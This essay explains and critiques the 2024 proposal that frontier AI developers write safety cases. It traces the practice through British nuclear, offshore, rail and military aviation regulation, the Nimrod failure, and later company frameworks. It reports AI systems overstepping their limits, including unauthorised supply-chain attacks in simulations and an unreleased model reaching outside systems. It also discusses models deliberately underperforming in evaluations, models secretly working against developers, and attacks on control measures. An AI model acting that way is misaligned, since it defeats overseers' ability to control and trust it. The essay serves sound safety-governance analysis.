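# Safety cases for frontier AI: the 2024 proposal by Buhl and colleagues at GovAI

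## What a safety case is and its record in nuclear power, aviation and other industries

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the United Kingdom, a company that wants to build a nuclear power station or run an oil platform must write one, and a regulator must accept it before the company may proceed. In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems write them too.

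Buhl and colleagues use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. They consider only catastrophic risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on those. Their main example is the decision to deploy a system (to release it to users or put it to work on real tasks), but they think a safety case could also inform a decision to start training one. They write about the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, partly because they know those jurisdictions best.

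### Argument, evidence and outcome

Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, but it leaves out three adjectives that appear in the ministry's 2007 standard for military equipment. The standard, as quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), requires the argument to provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", so a correct argument that no reviewer can follow does not qualify.

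Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a small example, an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The engineer begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, then defines its terms. "Routine use" means use as described in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The engineer writes a claim about each hazard, then splits the claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

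Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case reach a conclusion about the outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A checklist showing that the maker followed good practice is therefore not enough. A set of test reports on a pump would also fall short without an explanation of why those tests cover the ways the pump could hurt someone. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

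AI companies already had safety frameworks, which look similar to safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier systems. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish one before the AI Action Summit of 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had done so. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities and sets a capability threshold for each, at which the company must add safeguards. A safety case covers a single system, and its author may well argue that the system falls below every threshold in the framework. But because a company can comply fully with a framework whose thresholds are set at the wrong level, the author must then justify the thresholds and explain why a system below them is safe enough to release.

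The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to approve or refuse the next step. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues divide the document into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They recommend that the developer start it during design and keep it up to date after release.

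Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at the University of York, think that work on AI safety cases has badly neglected this last point. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and that the final tests are one step among many. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. Their stronger argument is that the proposal for AI draws its credibility from the hazardous industries, so the precedent doesn't support it if AI developers adopt the name without the methods. Even if developers do adopt the methods, how much support the precedent provides depends on what those industries did and how it turned out.

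### Accidents and licences

Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and traced much of its history to accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which required nuclear installations to have a licence and a safety case. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case requirement to 1965. Reviewing a safety case could be slow. When the electricity board wanted to adopt an American reactor design in the 1980s, a public inquiry that worked largely from the safety case took almost two years.

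Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published a report in 1990 that led to a formal safety case requirement for offshore installations. Railways came under a similar requirement in 1994, during privatisation and after a fire at King's Cross station and a derailment at Clapham. According to Buhl and colleagues, the regulator in all these industries must approve a safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate a facility. Cullen thought the operator should write the case primarily to assure itself that it had examined its risks systematically, and secondarily for the regulator.

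Before these reforms, companies typically showed that a plant was safe by complying with design rules. After the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A plant could satisfy every rule and still contain a hazard that no rule-writer had thought of. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, who worked on the North Sea regime at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, argues that platforms also differed too much, and their technology changed too quickly, for rule-writers to keep up. Still, the accidents showed only that design rules were not enough on their own. Cullen recommended using prescriptive rules and safety cases together, and British and Australian offshore law contain both.

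British law also supplies the usual standard for "safe enough", which is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Sujan and colleagues trace this standard to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty applies to a middle band of risks, between those too great for any operator to run and those too small to need further reduction.

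### Where aviation uses safety cases

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases are common in aviation, but this is true of only some parts of the industry. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for military aircraft. In air traffic management, providers write safety cases to obtain regulatory approval for a service or project, and EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) gives a method for writing them. Sujan and colleagues found that certification of civil aircraft does not require a safety case, and they observe that this branch of the industry has extremely low accident rates.

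Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of safety cases, makes the same distinction. Leveson (2014) wrote in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread, that most certification in aviation is prescriptive and that goal-based requirements there are "a rather recent phenomenon". Her example of a goal-based requirement is that a navigation system must be able to estimate the aircraft's position to within a stated distance, with a stated probability. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives an example of a prescriptive rule, which requires designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain cannot jam, and describes a gradual move from such rules towards assessments of probability.

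*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes civil aviation standards that prescribe a method from those that state an objective and leave the method open. Neither kind requires the manufacturer to make and defend its own overall argument for safety. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* thread proposed a definition of a safety case broad enough to include the ordinary certification practices of the American and European aviation authorities. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, which Buhl and colleagues adopt, safety cases are "common" for British military aircraft and air traffic management, but not for the certification of airliners, which most readers will think of first.

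The precedent for safety cases is also rather local for a proposal addressed to three jurisdictions. Leveson notes that whole regulatory regimes built on safety cases exist mainly in the United Kingdom and Australia, and that the United States uses them only in a very limited way. The six industries that Sujan and colleagues studied were all British.

### The Nimrod safety case

The most famous safety case, for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, was a bad one. Regulations of September 2002 had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, published in October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded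 that a careful one would have exposed the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

The Nimrod safety case had all the parties it needed. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately hid from its customer how many it had left that way. The Ministry of Defence team failed to read the reports carefully and later classified that hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The crews and engineers at its home base could have told these organisations more, but few knew that the safety case existed.

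Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted the ministry to write them in-house, make them much shorter, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued that December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, although Feakins and colleagues report that it considered risk cases and rejected them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he still called safety cases "invaluable". He also said that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had produced "paper safety", and that witnesses at an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described much the same thing, including auditors who followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

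### Whether safety cases work

Leveson sees a problem with safety cases beyond careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is confirmation bias: people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. According to Hawkins, she also complains that engineers write safety cases after the design is complete, when it is too late to change much, and treat them as paperwork. In the mailing-list thread, Leveson argued that a prescribed process is better protected against bias because a company that simply follows it does not choose which information to show the regulator.

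That is true of the company, but somebody has to choose the process. Wilkinson points out that prescriptive rules also imply that whoever follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method. They reject the criticism that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Hawkins's remedy requires the engineer to stop after each round of claims and look for reasons why those claims might be false, and an independent reviewer later does the same.

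Nobody has shown whether safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted them because it seemed obviously better to spell out one's reasoning than to leave it implicit. A review of the British rules for onshore chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Serious railway accidents kept declining after 1994, but the railways were privatised at the same time, and no one can separate the effect of privatisation from that of safety cases. Leveson wrote in 2011 that offshore oil, which uses safety cases, had a much higher accident rate than other industries. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. He concedes that major accidents are too rare to draw firm conclusions from the figures, and that there have been few rigorous studies.

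Buhl and colleagues make the same concession, but add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. They cite *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017). According to Habli and colleagues, the report is based on a literature review, which contained very little systematic evidence, and on interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. The approval of people who write safety cases for a living is some evidence that they work, but it cannot show that the same effort would have done less good elsewhere. Habli and colleagues want to know whether a regime of safety cases is better than the alternatives, and if so, where and how. The best evidence in Wilkinson's reply is for a more modest benefit. He quotes a 2003 review of the British offshore regime, which found good support for the view that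 the regime had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way.

Wilkinson's main answer to the charge of bias is that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by regulators whose status and pay give them enough authority to make it count. He says Leveson pays them too little attention. The Nimrod example partly supports him, since a reviewer who had read the reports would almost certainly have noticed that most of the hazards were unresolved. But it also shows that appointing a reviewer doesn't ensure a proper review. Sujan and colleagues found that several industries had only vague criteria for an acceptable safety case, and that regulators had too few people qualified to judge one. When American officials considered the British system after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the law professor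 Rena Steinzor counted between 55 and 60 federal inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities.

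## The four parts of a safety case for a frontier AI system

A regulator can review only what a developer writes down, and in 2024 AI developers had no established method for writing a safety case. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketched one for an imaginary system. They offer it only as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case with this structure or content would be sound, even for near-future systems. Its numbers are still useful because they show how much each of the four parts has to contribute.

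### Scope and objective

The scope of a safety case describes the system, setting and period for which the argument holds, and the argument's assumptions. The imaginary system is a neural network with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developer trains it on web text using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then uses human feedback to make it helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff.

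The developer also has to say how much the system may change before the safety case no longer applies. The sketch includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and another for extra training with about 10% of the original computing power. Once the system exceeds these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. The argument therefore has to cover a somewhat stronger system than the one the evaluators test. Buhl and colleagues list how to account for such later improvements as an open question.

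Buhl and colleagues also warn that the scope of a frontier AI safety case will tend to be very broad. The maker of an insulin pump can list its hazards, but nobody can assess every way millions of people might use a general-purpose system. Developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

The objective defines what counts as safe enough. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. There is no consensus on this number. Seven months earlier, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave 0.1% over a whole deployment as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. For a one-year deployment, that is ten thousand times higher. Buhl and colleagues expect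 early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as a plain statement that the risk is acceptable, or a capability threshold as a proxy for risk.

### What testing cannot show

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how demanding the limit in the sketch is. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate after *n* years without a catastrophe. To get this bound down to 10⁻⁷, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running a million copies at once would not shorten this, because the limit applies to the whole deployment. Even the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 years.

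The developer therefore has to argue from things it can measure, such as whether the system can complete certain tasks. Suppose the argument needs five independent subclaims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A system can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is wrong, so the remaining 23% is not the probability of disaster. But the yearly probability of catastrophe when at least one subclaim is false would have to be below roughly 4 in 10 million to keep the overall probability within the limit of 10⁻⁷. Tests of the five subclaims provide no evidence that the probability is that low, so the argument also has to explain what steps a catastrophe would require and which obstacles would remain if one of the subclaims were false.

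In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the developer's confidence in that claim. A forecaster who predicts sun all day, knowing that such forecasts fail one time in twenty, can be 95% confident in the prediction. Similarly, a developer can make a strong claim with little confidence or a weaker one with more. A board that sees only a claimed probability of 10⁻⁷ can't tell how confident the developer is in it.

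Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence for a small fragment of a published safety case, which concerned whether a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of the fragment's seven components. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about claims concerning future events.

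Their method is known to penalize more thorough safety cases, because each added claim lowers the total. It also treats the claims as independent, although several may depend on the same team and budget. Independent lines of argument for the same conclusion would raise the total. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence, mainly because doing so exposes weak points, but they leave open whether developers can ever justify the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

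### Four kinds of argument

Buhl and colleagues define the argument as a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets its objective. The evidence is the observable facts that support the lowest claims. In the sketch, the developer argues that the system crosses none of several "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The developer's evidence is a report identifying the risks, a consultation with experts on where the red lines belong, test results, a report from outside testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and a forecast of later improvements.

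This is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Buhl and colleagues take from Clymer and colleagues:

- In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. It needs evidence that the system fails well-chosen tasks after the testers have done their best to help it succeed.
- In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring and restricted access. It needs evidence that skilled attackers, including the system itself, cannot get past those measures.
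- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. It needs evidence of good behaviour across a wide range of situations, and reasons to think that the system is not merely behaving well while it waits for an opportunity.
- In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the system is safe. It needs evidence that the advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers, and that they are honest.

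Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as systems became more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a reason why control arguments would eventually fail too. These arguments depend on the assumption that human testers can find any attack the system could find, which becomes hard to defend once the system is as capable as human experts.

### An inability argument for cyberattacks

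Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument in detail a month after the proposal. They chose a qualitative objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Two of the proposal's five authors helped to write the template, so they probably didn't mean the proposal's 10⁻⁷ figure literally.

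The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically competent person with no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest routes, assuming that a system unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

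Next, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a target to find a hidden string of characters. The developer measures how well people at different skill levels do without help, then checks that the system does not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer must show that the testers got the system's best performance by giving it tools and extra training, and that the system was not deliberately underperforming.

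Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to the template, which are reasons that would undercut a claim even though the evidence for it is real. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might show confirmation bias by choosing tasks that the system happens to fail. A hostile state might train the system on secret collections of software flaws that the evaluators do not have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for this, but leave most of the defeaters for future developers to answer.

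Novel attacks cause a deeper problem because developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template relies instead on watching for such attacks after release, updating the safety case and, if necessary, switching the system off. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer then has to assess the risk that its monitoring will miss an attack, which is very hard when the attack is unknown. The developer also can't switch off a system whose files it has published, since anyone may have a copy.

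### Whether inability arguments have run out

Buhl and colleagues predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments but could not rely on them for long, because systems would eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. Systems have now done so in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in.

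According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to assume it could break into any real company. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, but that can't be used to defend an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards.

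Goemans and colleagues set their example threshold low, at the apprentice level. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute ranks cyber tasks in four levels, with apprentice second from the bottom and expert at the top. In April 2026, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. A developer could hardly argue that a non-expert using such a system without safeguards would remain below apprentice level.

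Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inability argument fails if the developer cannot rule out the capability. Astra did show limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, where it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

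The prediction has come true sooner for lesser dangers than for the worst ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. The company relies on safeguards for known weapons. For novel weapons, it still argues from inability, saying that the model shares several of an earlier model's weaknesses, which limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company also reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

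How far these arguments still hold depends on where the developer sets its thresholds and on whether it has tests that a system can still fail. Anthropic updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, a document that describes the risks a developer sees but need not conclude that its system is safe. A test that every new model passes cannot show that any of them lacks the capability being tested. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that its tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", which left the company to rely on impressions.

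### How well developers can support the other arguments

Much of the argument in a safety case now depends on safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave Fable extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for general use. Because the underlying model is the same, the case for releasing Fable to everyone must depend on those safeguards wherever Mythos has dangerous capabilities.

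The published evidence for safeguards shows progress, but it is nowhere near the limit in the original sketch. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (this calculation is not OpenAI's). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts riskier users, so this is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed. But refusal rates alone cannot support a claim about one-in-ten-million events. Anthropic says it has found no critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5, which is reassuring only to the extent that its testers search as well as attackers would.

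Trustworthiness arguments look weaker still. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. A developer making a trustworthiness argument would have to explain this behaviour, although it does not prove that the model would do the same in real use.

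Buhl and colleagues foresaw these difficulties and name two technical challenges, agreeing on a method for writing safety cases and inventing safeguards good enough to assure the safety of much more capable systems. Both are hard because developers do not understand in detail how their systems work, and because experts disagree about how much assurance existing techniques provide. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases anyway, since practice will improve the method, but they advise decision-makers not to rely on the early ones. If safeguards are too weak for anyone to write an adequate safety case for a dangerous system, they say, the developer should not deploy it. By that standard, the thin evidence for control and trustworthiness is a reason to delay a release rather than to skip the safety case.

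### Borrowing the methods as well as the name

To support their charge that AI developers may adopt the name without the methods, Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the proposals as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that people can usefully apply to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, AI developers should use safety cases.

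They then add a condition: unless AI researchers bring over some of the relevant techniques, the second step becomes irrelevant.

Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet. Goemans and colleagues use an established notation from safety engineering and draw on templates for autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every paper they surveyed borrows something from the field. The dispute is over whether AI researchers have borrowed the parts of safety engineering that make a safety case worth having.

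Feakins and colleagues think the most important part is using the safety case to guide design as well as to justify a finished system. A developer following the older practice might change the training data so that the system learns less about weapons. Before building a new kind of model, its managers might also ask whether better performance would justify making the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for offering evidence for its claim about novel cyberattacks without an argument to connect the two. In the same part of the template, Barrett and colleagues could not find a convincing way to assess the remaining risk.

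In a box on the system's life cycle, Buhl and colleagues say developers should use an early draft of the safety case to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, and to find gaps while there is still time to fill them. After release, the developer should check its assumptions against what happens. If the safety case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate and update the safety case when a new jailbreak appears.

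The objection therefore applies to the proposal's worked example but not to its advice. None of the five items of evidence in the sketch concerns a design decision. The training process appears only in the scope, as a description of the system, and the developer draws no conclusion about safety from it. One reason for this gap, beyond neglect, is that AI developers often cannot say how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to test the result. An engineer, by contrast, can usually explain why a stronger part makes an engine safer.

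Inability arguments made this gap easier to tolerate, since a system too weak to do harm is safe however its developer built it. A developer that relies on trustworthiness has to address how it trained the system. Anthropic attempts this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, where it claims that its training processes are unlikely to have produced a hidden and pervasive tendency to act against the company's intentions. Based on the training processes alone, it calls such a tendency "somewhat unlikely".

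## The argument for safety cases inside AI companies

Buhl and colleagues think AI companies should write safety cases whether or not a regulator asks for them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Writing out the whole argument for a system's safety exposes errors and gaps in the developer's risk assessment.
2. The method fits any system, because it leaves the developer free to choose its own tests and safeguards.
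3. The extra cost is small for a company that already manages risk well.
4. The company's leaders will use the safety case when they decide whether to train or release a system.

Buhl and colleagues defend the benefits and cost of safety cases at some length, but mostly assume that company leaders will pay attention to them. The alternative they have in mind is a company that gives its managers separate, unconnected test results and reports.

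An explicit argument lets a reviewer spot claims without evidence. When a safeguard stops working after release, the developer can trace which claims depended on it. Two experts who disagree about a system can find the exact step they disagree about, and a board member who has never used the system can learn why a particular test matters. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that set out the four kinds of argument, says that thinking about safety cases made him worry about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from this kind of clearer thinking.

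### How a safety case would fit into a company

Buhl and colleagues propose using safety cases alongside a developer's safety framework. A safety case records that the developer has followed its framework for a particular system. It also requires the developer to justify the framework itself, including its capability thresholds.

Safety cases also make a company's safety framework more flexible. A company cannot sensibly name the exact safeguards it will use on a system that does not exist yet. It can instead promise an outcome, for example that its safeguards will be "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", and later use a safety case to argue that they are. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards are sufficient without seeing the argument, whereas they can check fairly easily whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

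Buhl and colleagues propose that one team write the safety case, a separate team review and approve it, and the company's leaders make the decision. Choosing the reviewers is awkward because an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team, but its members may have less time and less experience with the models. Outside organisations can partly make up for this by repeating a test or reviewing the whole document for the board.

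### Necessary but not sufficient

Buhl and colleagues ask companies to commit to deploying future generations of systems only after a safety case has passed internal review. This seems at odds with their advice that decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because the commitment makes a passing safety case necessary for release, but not sufficient. Once a safety case passes, the company's leaders still have to decide whether to release the system, and they may want more evidence, a smaller release or more time.

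A safety case review can be a good reason to stop even if it is too lenient to be a good reason to go ahead. Suppose reviewers pass 95% of the safety cases for safe systems but, because their methods are immature, also pass 60% of those for dangerous ones. If a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the review, a pass raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to only about 61%, while a failure lowers it to about 11%.

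The timing also eases the tension, because it leaves companies time to practise. The commitment applies mainly to future generations of AI systems, and Buhl and colleagues say only that companies "could also consider" making it for the next generation.

A strict requirement could also block a safe system if the reasons for thinking it safe are hard to write down. Buhl and colleagues say in a footnote that they find this hard to imagine in practice. The more likely failure is that managers treat meeting the requirement as permission to proceed.

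### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. He thinks writing a safety case would be bad for researchers' judgement because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. This applies Leveson's worry about confirmation bias to the same researchers whose thinking Clymer hopes safety cases will make clearer. Both effects could be real, since a researcher who has to fill in every step may notice a missing one, then fill it with the first plausible claim that supports the conclusion.

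Buhl and colleagues answer the worry mainly by separating the people who write a safety case from those who review it. For regulators, they also suggest having a third party write a "risk case", an idea from Clymer's 2024 paper. The third party attacks the developer's safety case or argues that the system is dangerous, and the regulator reads both documents. A company's board could also commission a risk case.

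Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's idea of a "risk case". This is weak evidence against having a separate critic, because his "risk case" was the safety case itself under a new name.

Clymer, who helped develop safety cases, now prefers risk reports for the near term. He thinks companies could already write comprehensive safety cases for today's systems, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. Greenblatt also favours risk reports. He argues that experts disagree so much about the dangers that collecting the relevant evidence would help more than trying to prove safety.

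The weakness of a risk report is that it doesn't set out when a system must be held back, so a company can publish an accurate report on a dangerous system and still release it. The company could not honestly write a safety case for that system, because a safety case has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Which document is more useful therefore depends on whether the company would hold back a system it could not show to be safe.

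### Whether leaders would hold back

If very powerful AI arrives within about four years, Greenblatt expects companies to be unable to write strong safety cases for it, because they will not have secured their systems well enough or dealt with the possibility that a model is secretly working against them. He also thinks they are unlikely to slow down voluntarily for that reason. He thinks safety cases would have some influence on companies, but expects it to be small, especially at the less responsible ones. He also worries that researchers are designing tests that would be included in a safety case if the system passed, but would not change anyone's decision if it failed.

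Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, complains more broadly that AI safety researchers concentrate far too much on situations with enough political will to adopt costly and inconvenient measures, and he counts safety cases as an example.

One reply is that developers who want to release a potentially dangerous system should have to explain why it is safe enough, even if they are reluctant to do so. This is a good argument for requiring safety cases, but it gives no reason to expect companies to impose the requirement on themselves.

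Events in 2026 give slightly more reason to hope that leaders will accept delays. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report from late September, says that the company had just announced a pause in training its newest models. These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop training, but not that its managers would do so because a reviewer had found a flaw in an argument. The August pause came after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests, and the September announcement followed reports of AI agents behaving unexpectedly.

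### Fit and cost

The claim that the method fits any system is true only in the sense that a developer can use any kind of test or safeguard in a safety case, so the format will not become obsolete when techniques change. This flexibility does not guarantee that anyone can write a good safety case for a given system.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, makes this point as a member of the safety engineering community at York. Engineers first decide which parts of the world count as the system. If they draw that boundary too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. They then describe the conditions in which people will use the system. Here they usually concentrate on harm from intended use and set aside deliberate misuse, which is among the main dangers that AI companies worry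 about. Long argues that anyone who tries to follow these steps for a highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work.

Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risk from the cost of documenting it. They argue that a company that already keeps its public commitments on managing risk should face little extra cost beyond writing the safety case, and that templates and industry standards can make the writing cheaper. This claim is almost true by definition, since it assumes that the company has already paid for managing the risk, which is the difficult part.

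That part can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI would presumably need to monitor its models even without a safety case, so this is not a cost of the safety case itself. But it suggests how much a company may have to spend before the remaining cost of a safety case is small.

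### What the companies have adopted

Google DeepMind has come closest to the commitment that Buhl and colleagues recommend. Since February 2025, its policy has required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level". Version 3.1 of the policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the requirement to external deployments. The safety case supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the "appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company. If the developers materially change the safety case, it goes back for review.

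Google's policy is a proper safety case rule, because somebody has to judge the outcome before release. It is narrower than the proposal because it treats a model that reaches none of Google's capability levels as acceptable without a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case there too, to justify the thresholds themselves. The policy also doesn't name the governance function or require its members to be independent of the team that wrote the safety case.

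The standard of acceptable risk is also flexible. When a model could help people do harm, Google may take into account that releasing it adds little risk because other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Buhl and colleagues allow comparative objectives, and mention the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. Human drivers are a fairly steady standard, but if each AI company measures itself against its least careful competitor, all of them could meet the standard while total risk grows.

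Anthropic had said it would write safety cases for models above certain risk thresholds, but it now publishes risk reports. Parts of its August 2026 report, such as the argument about hidden tendencies, read like a safety case, but a risk report does not have to meet the definition that Buhl and colleagues use. The report is close to what Clymer and Greenblatt recommend. Its length of 186 pages is a reason for some caution, given Haddon-Cave's advice to keep such documents short.

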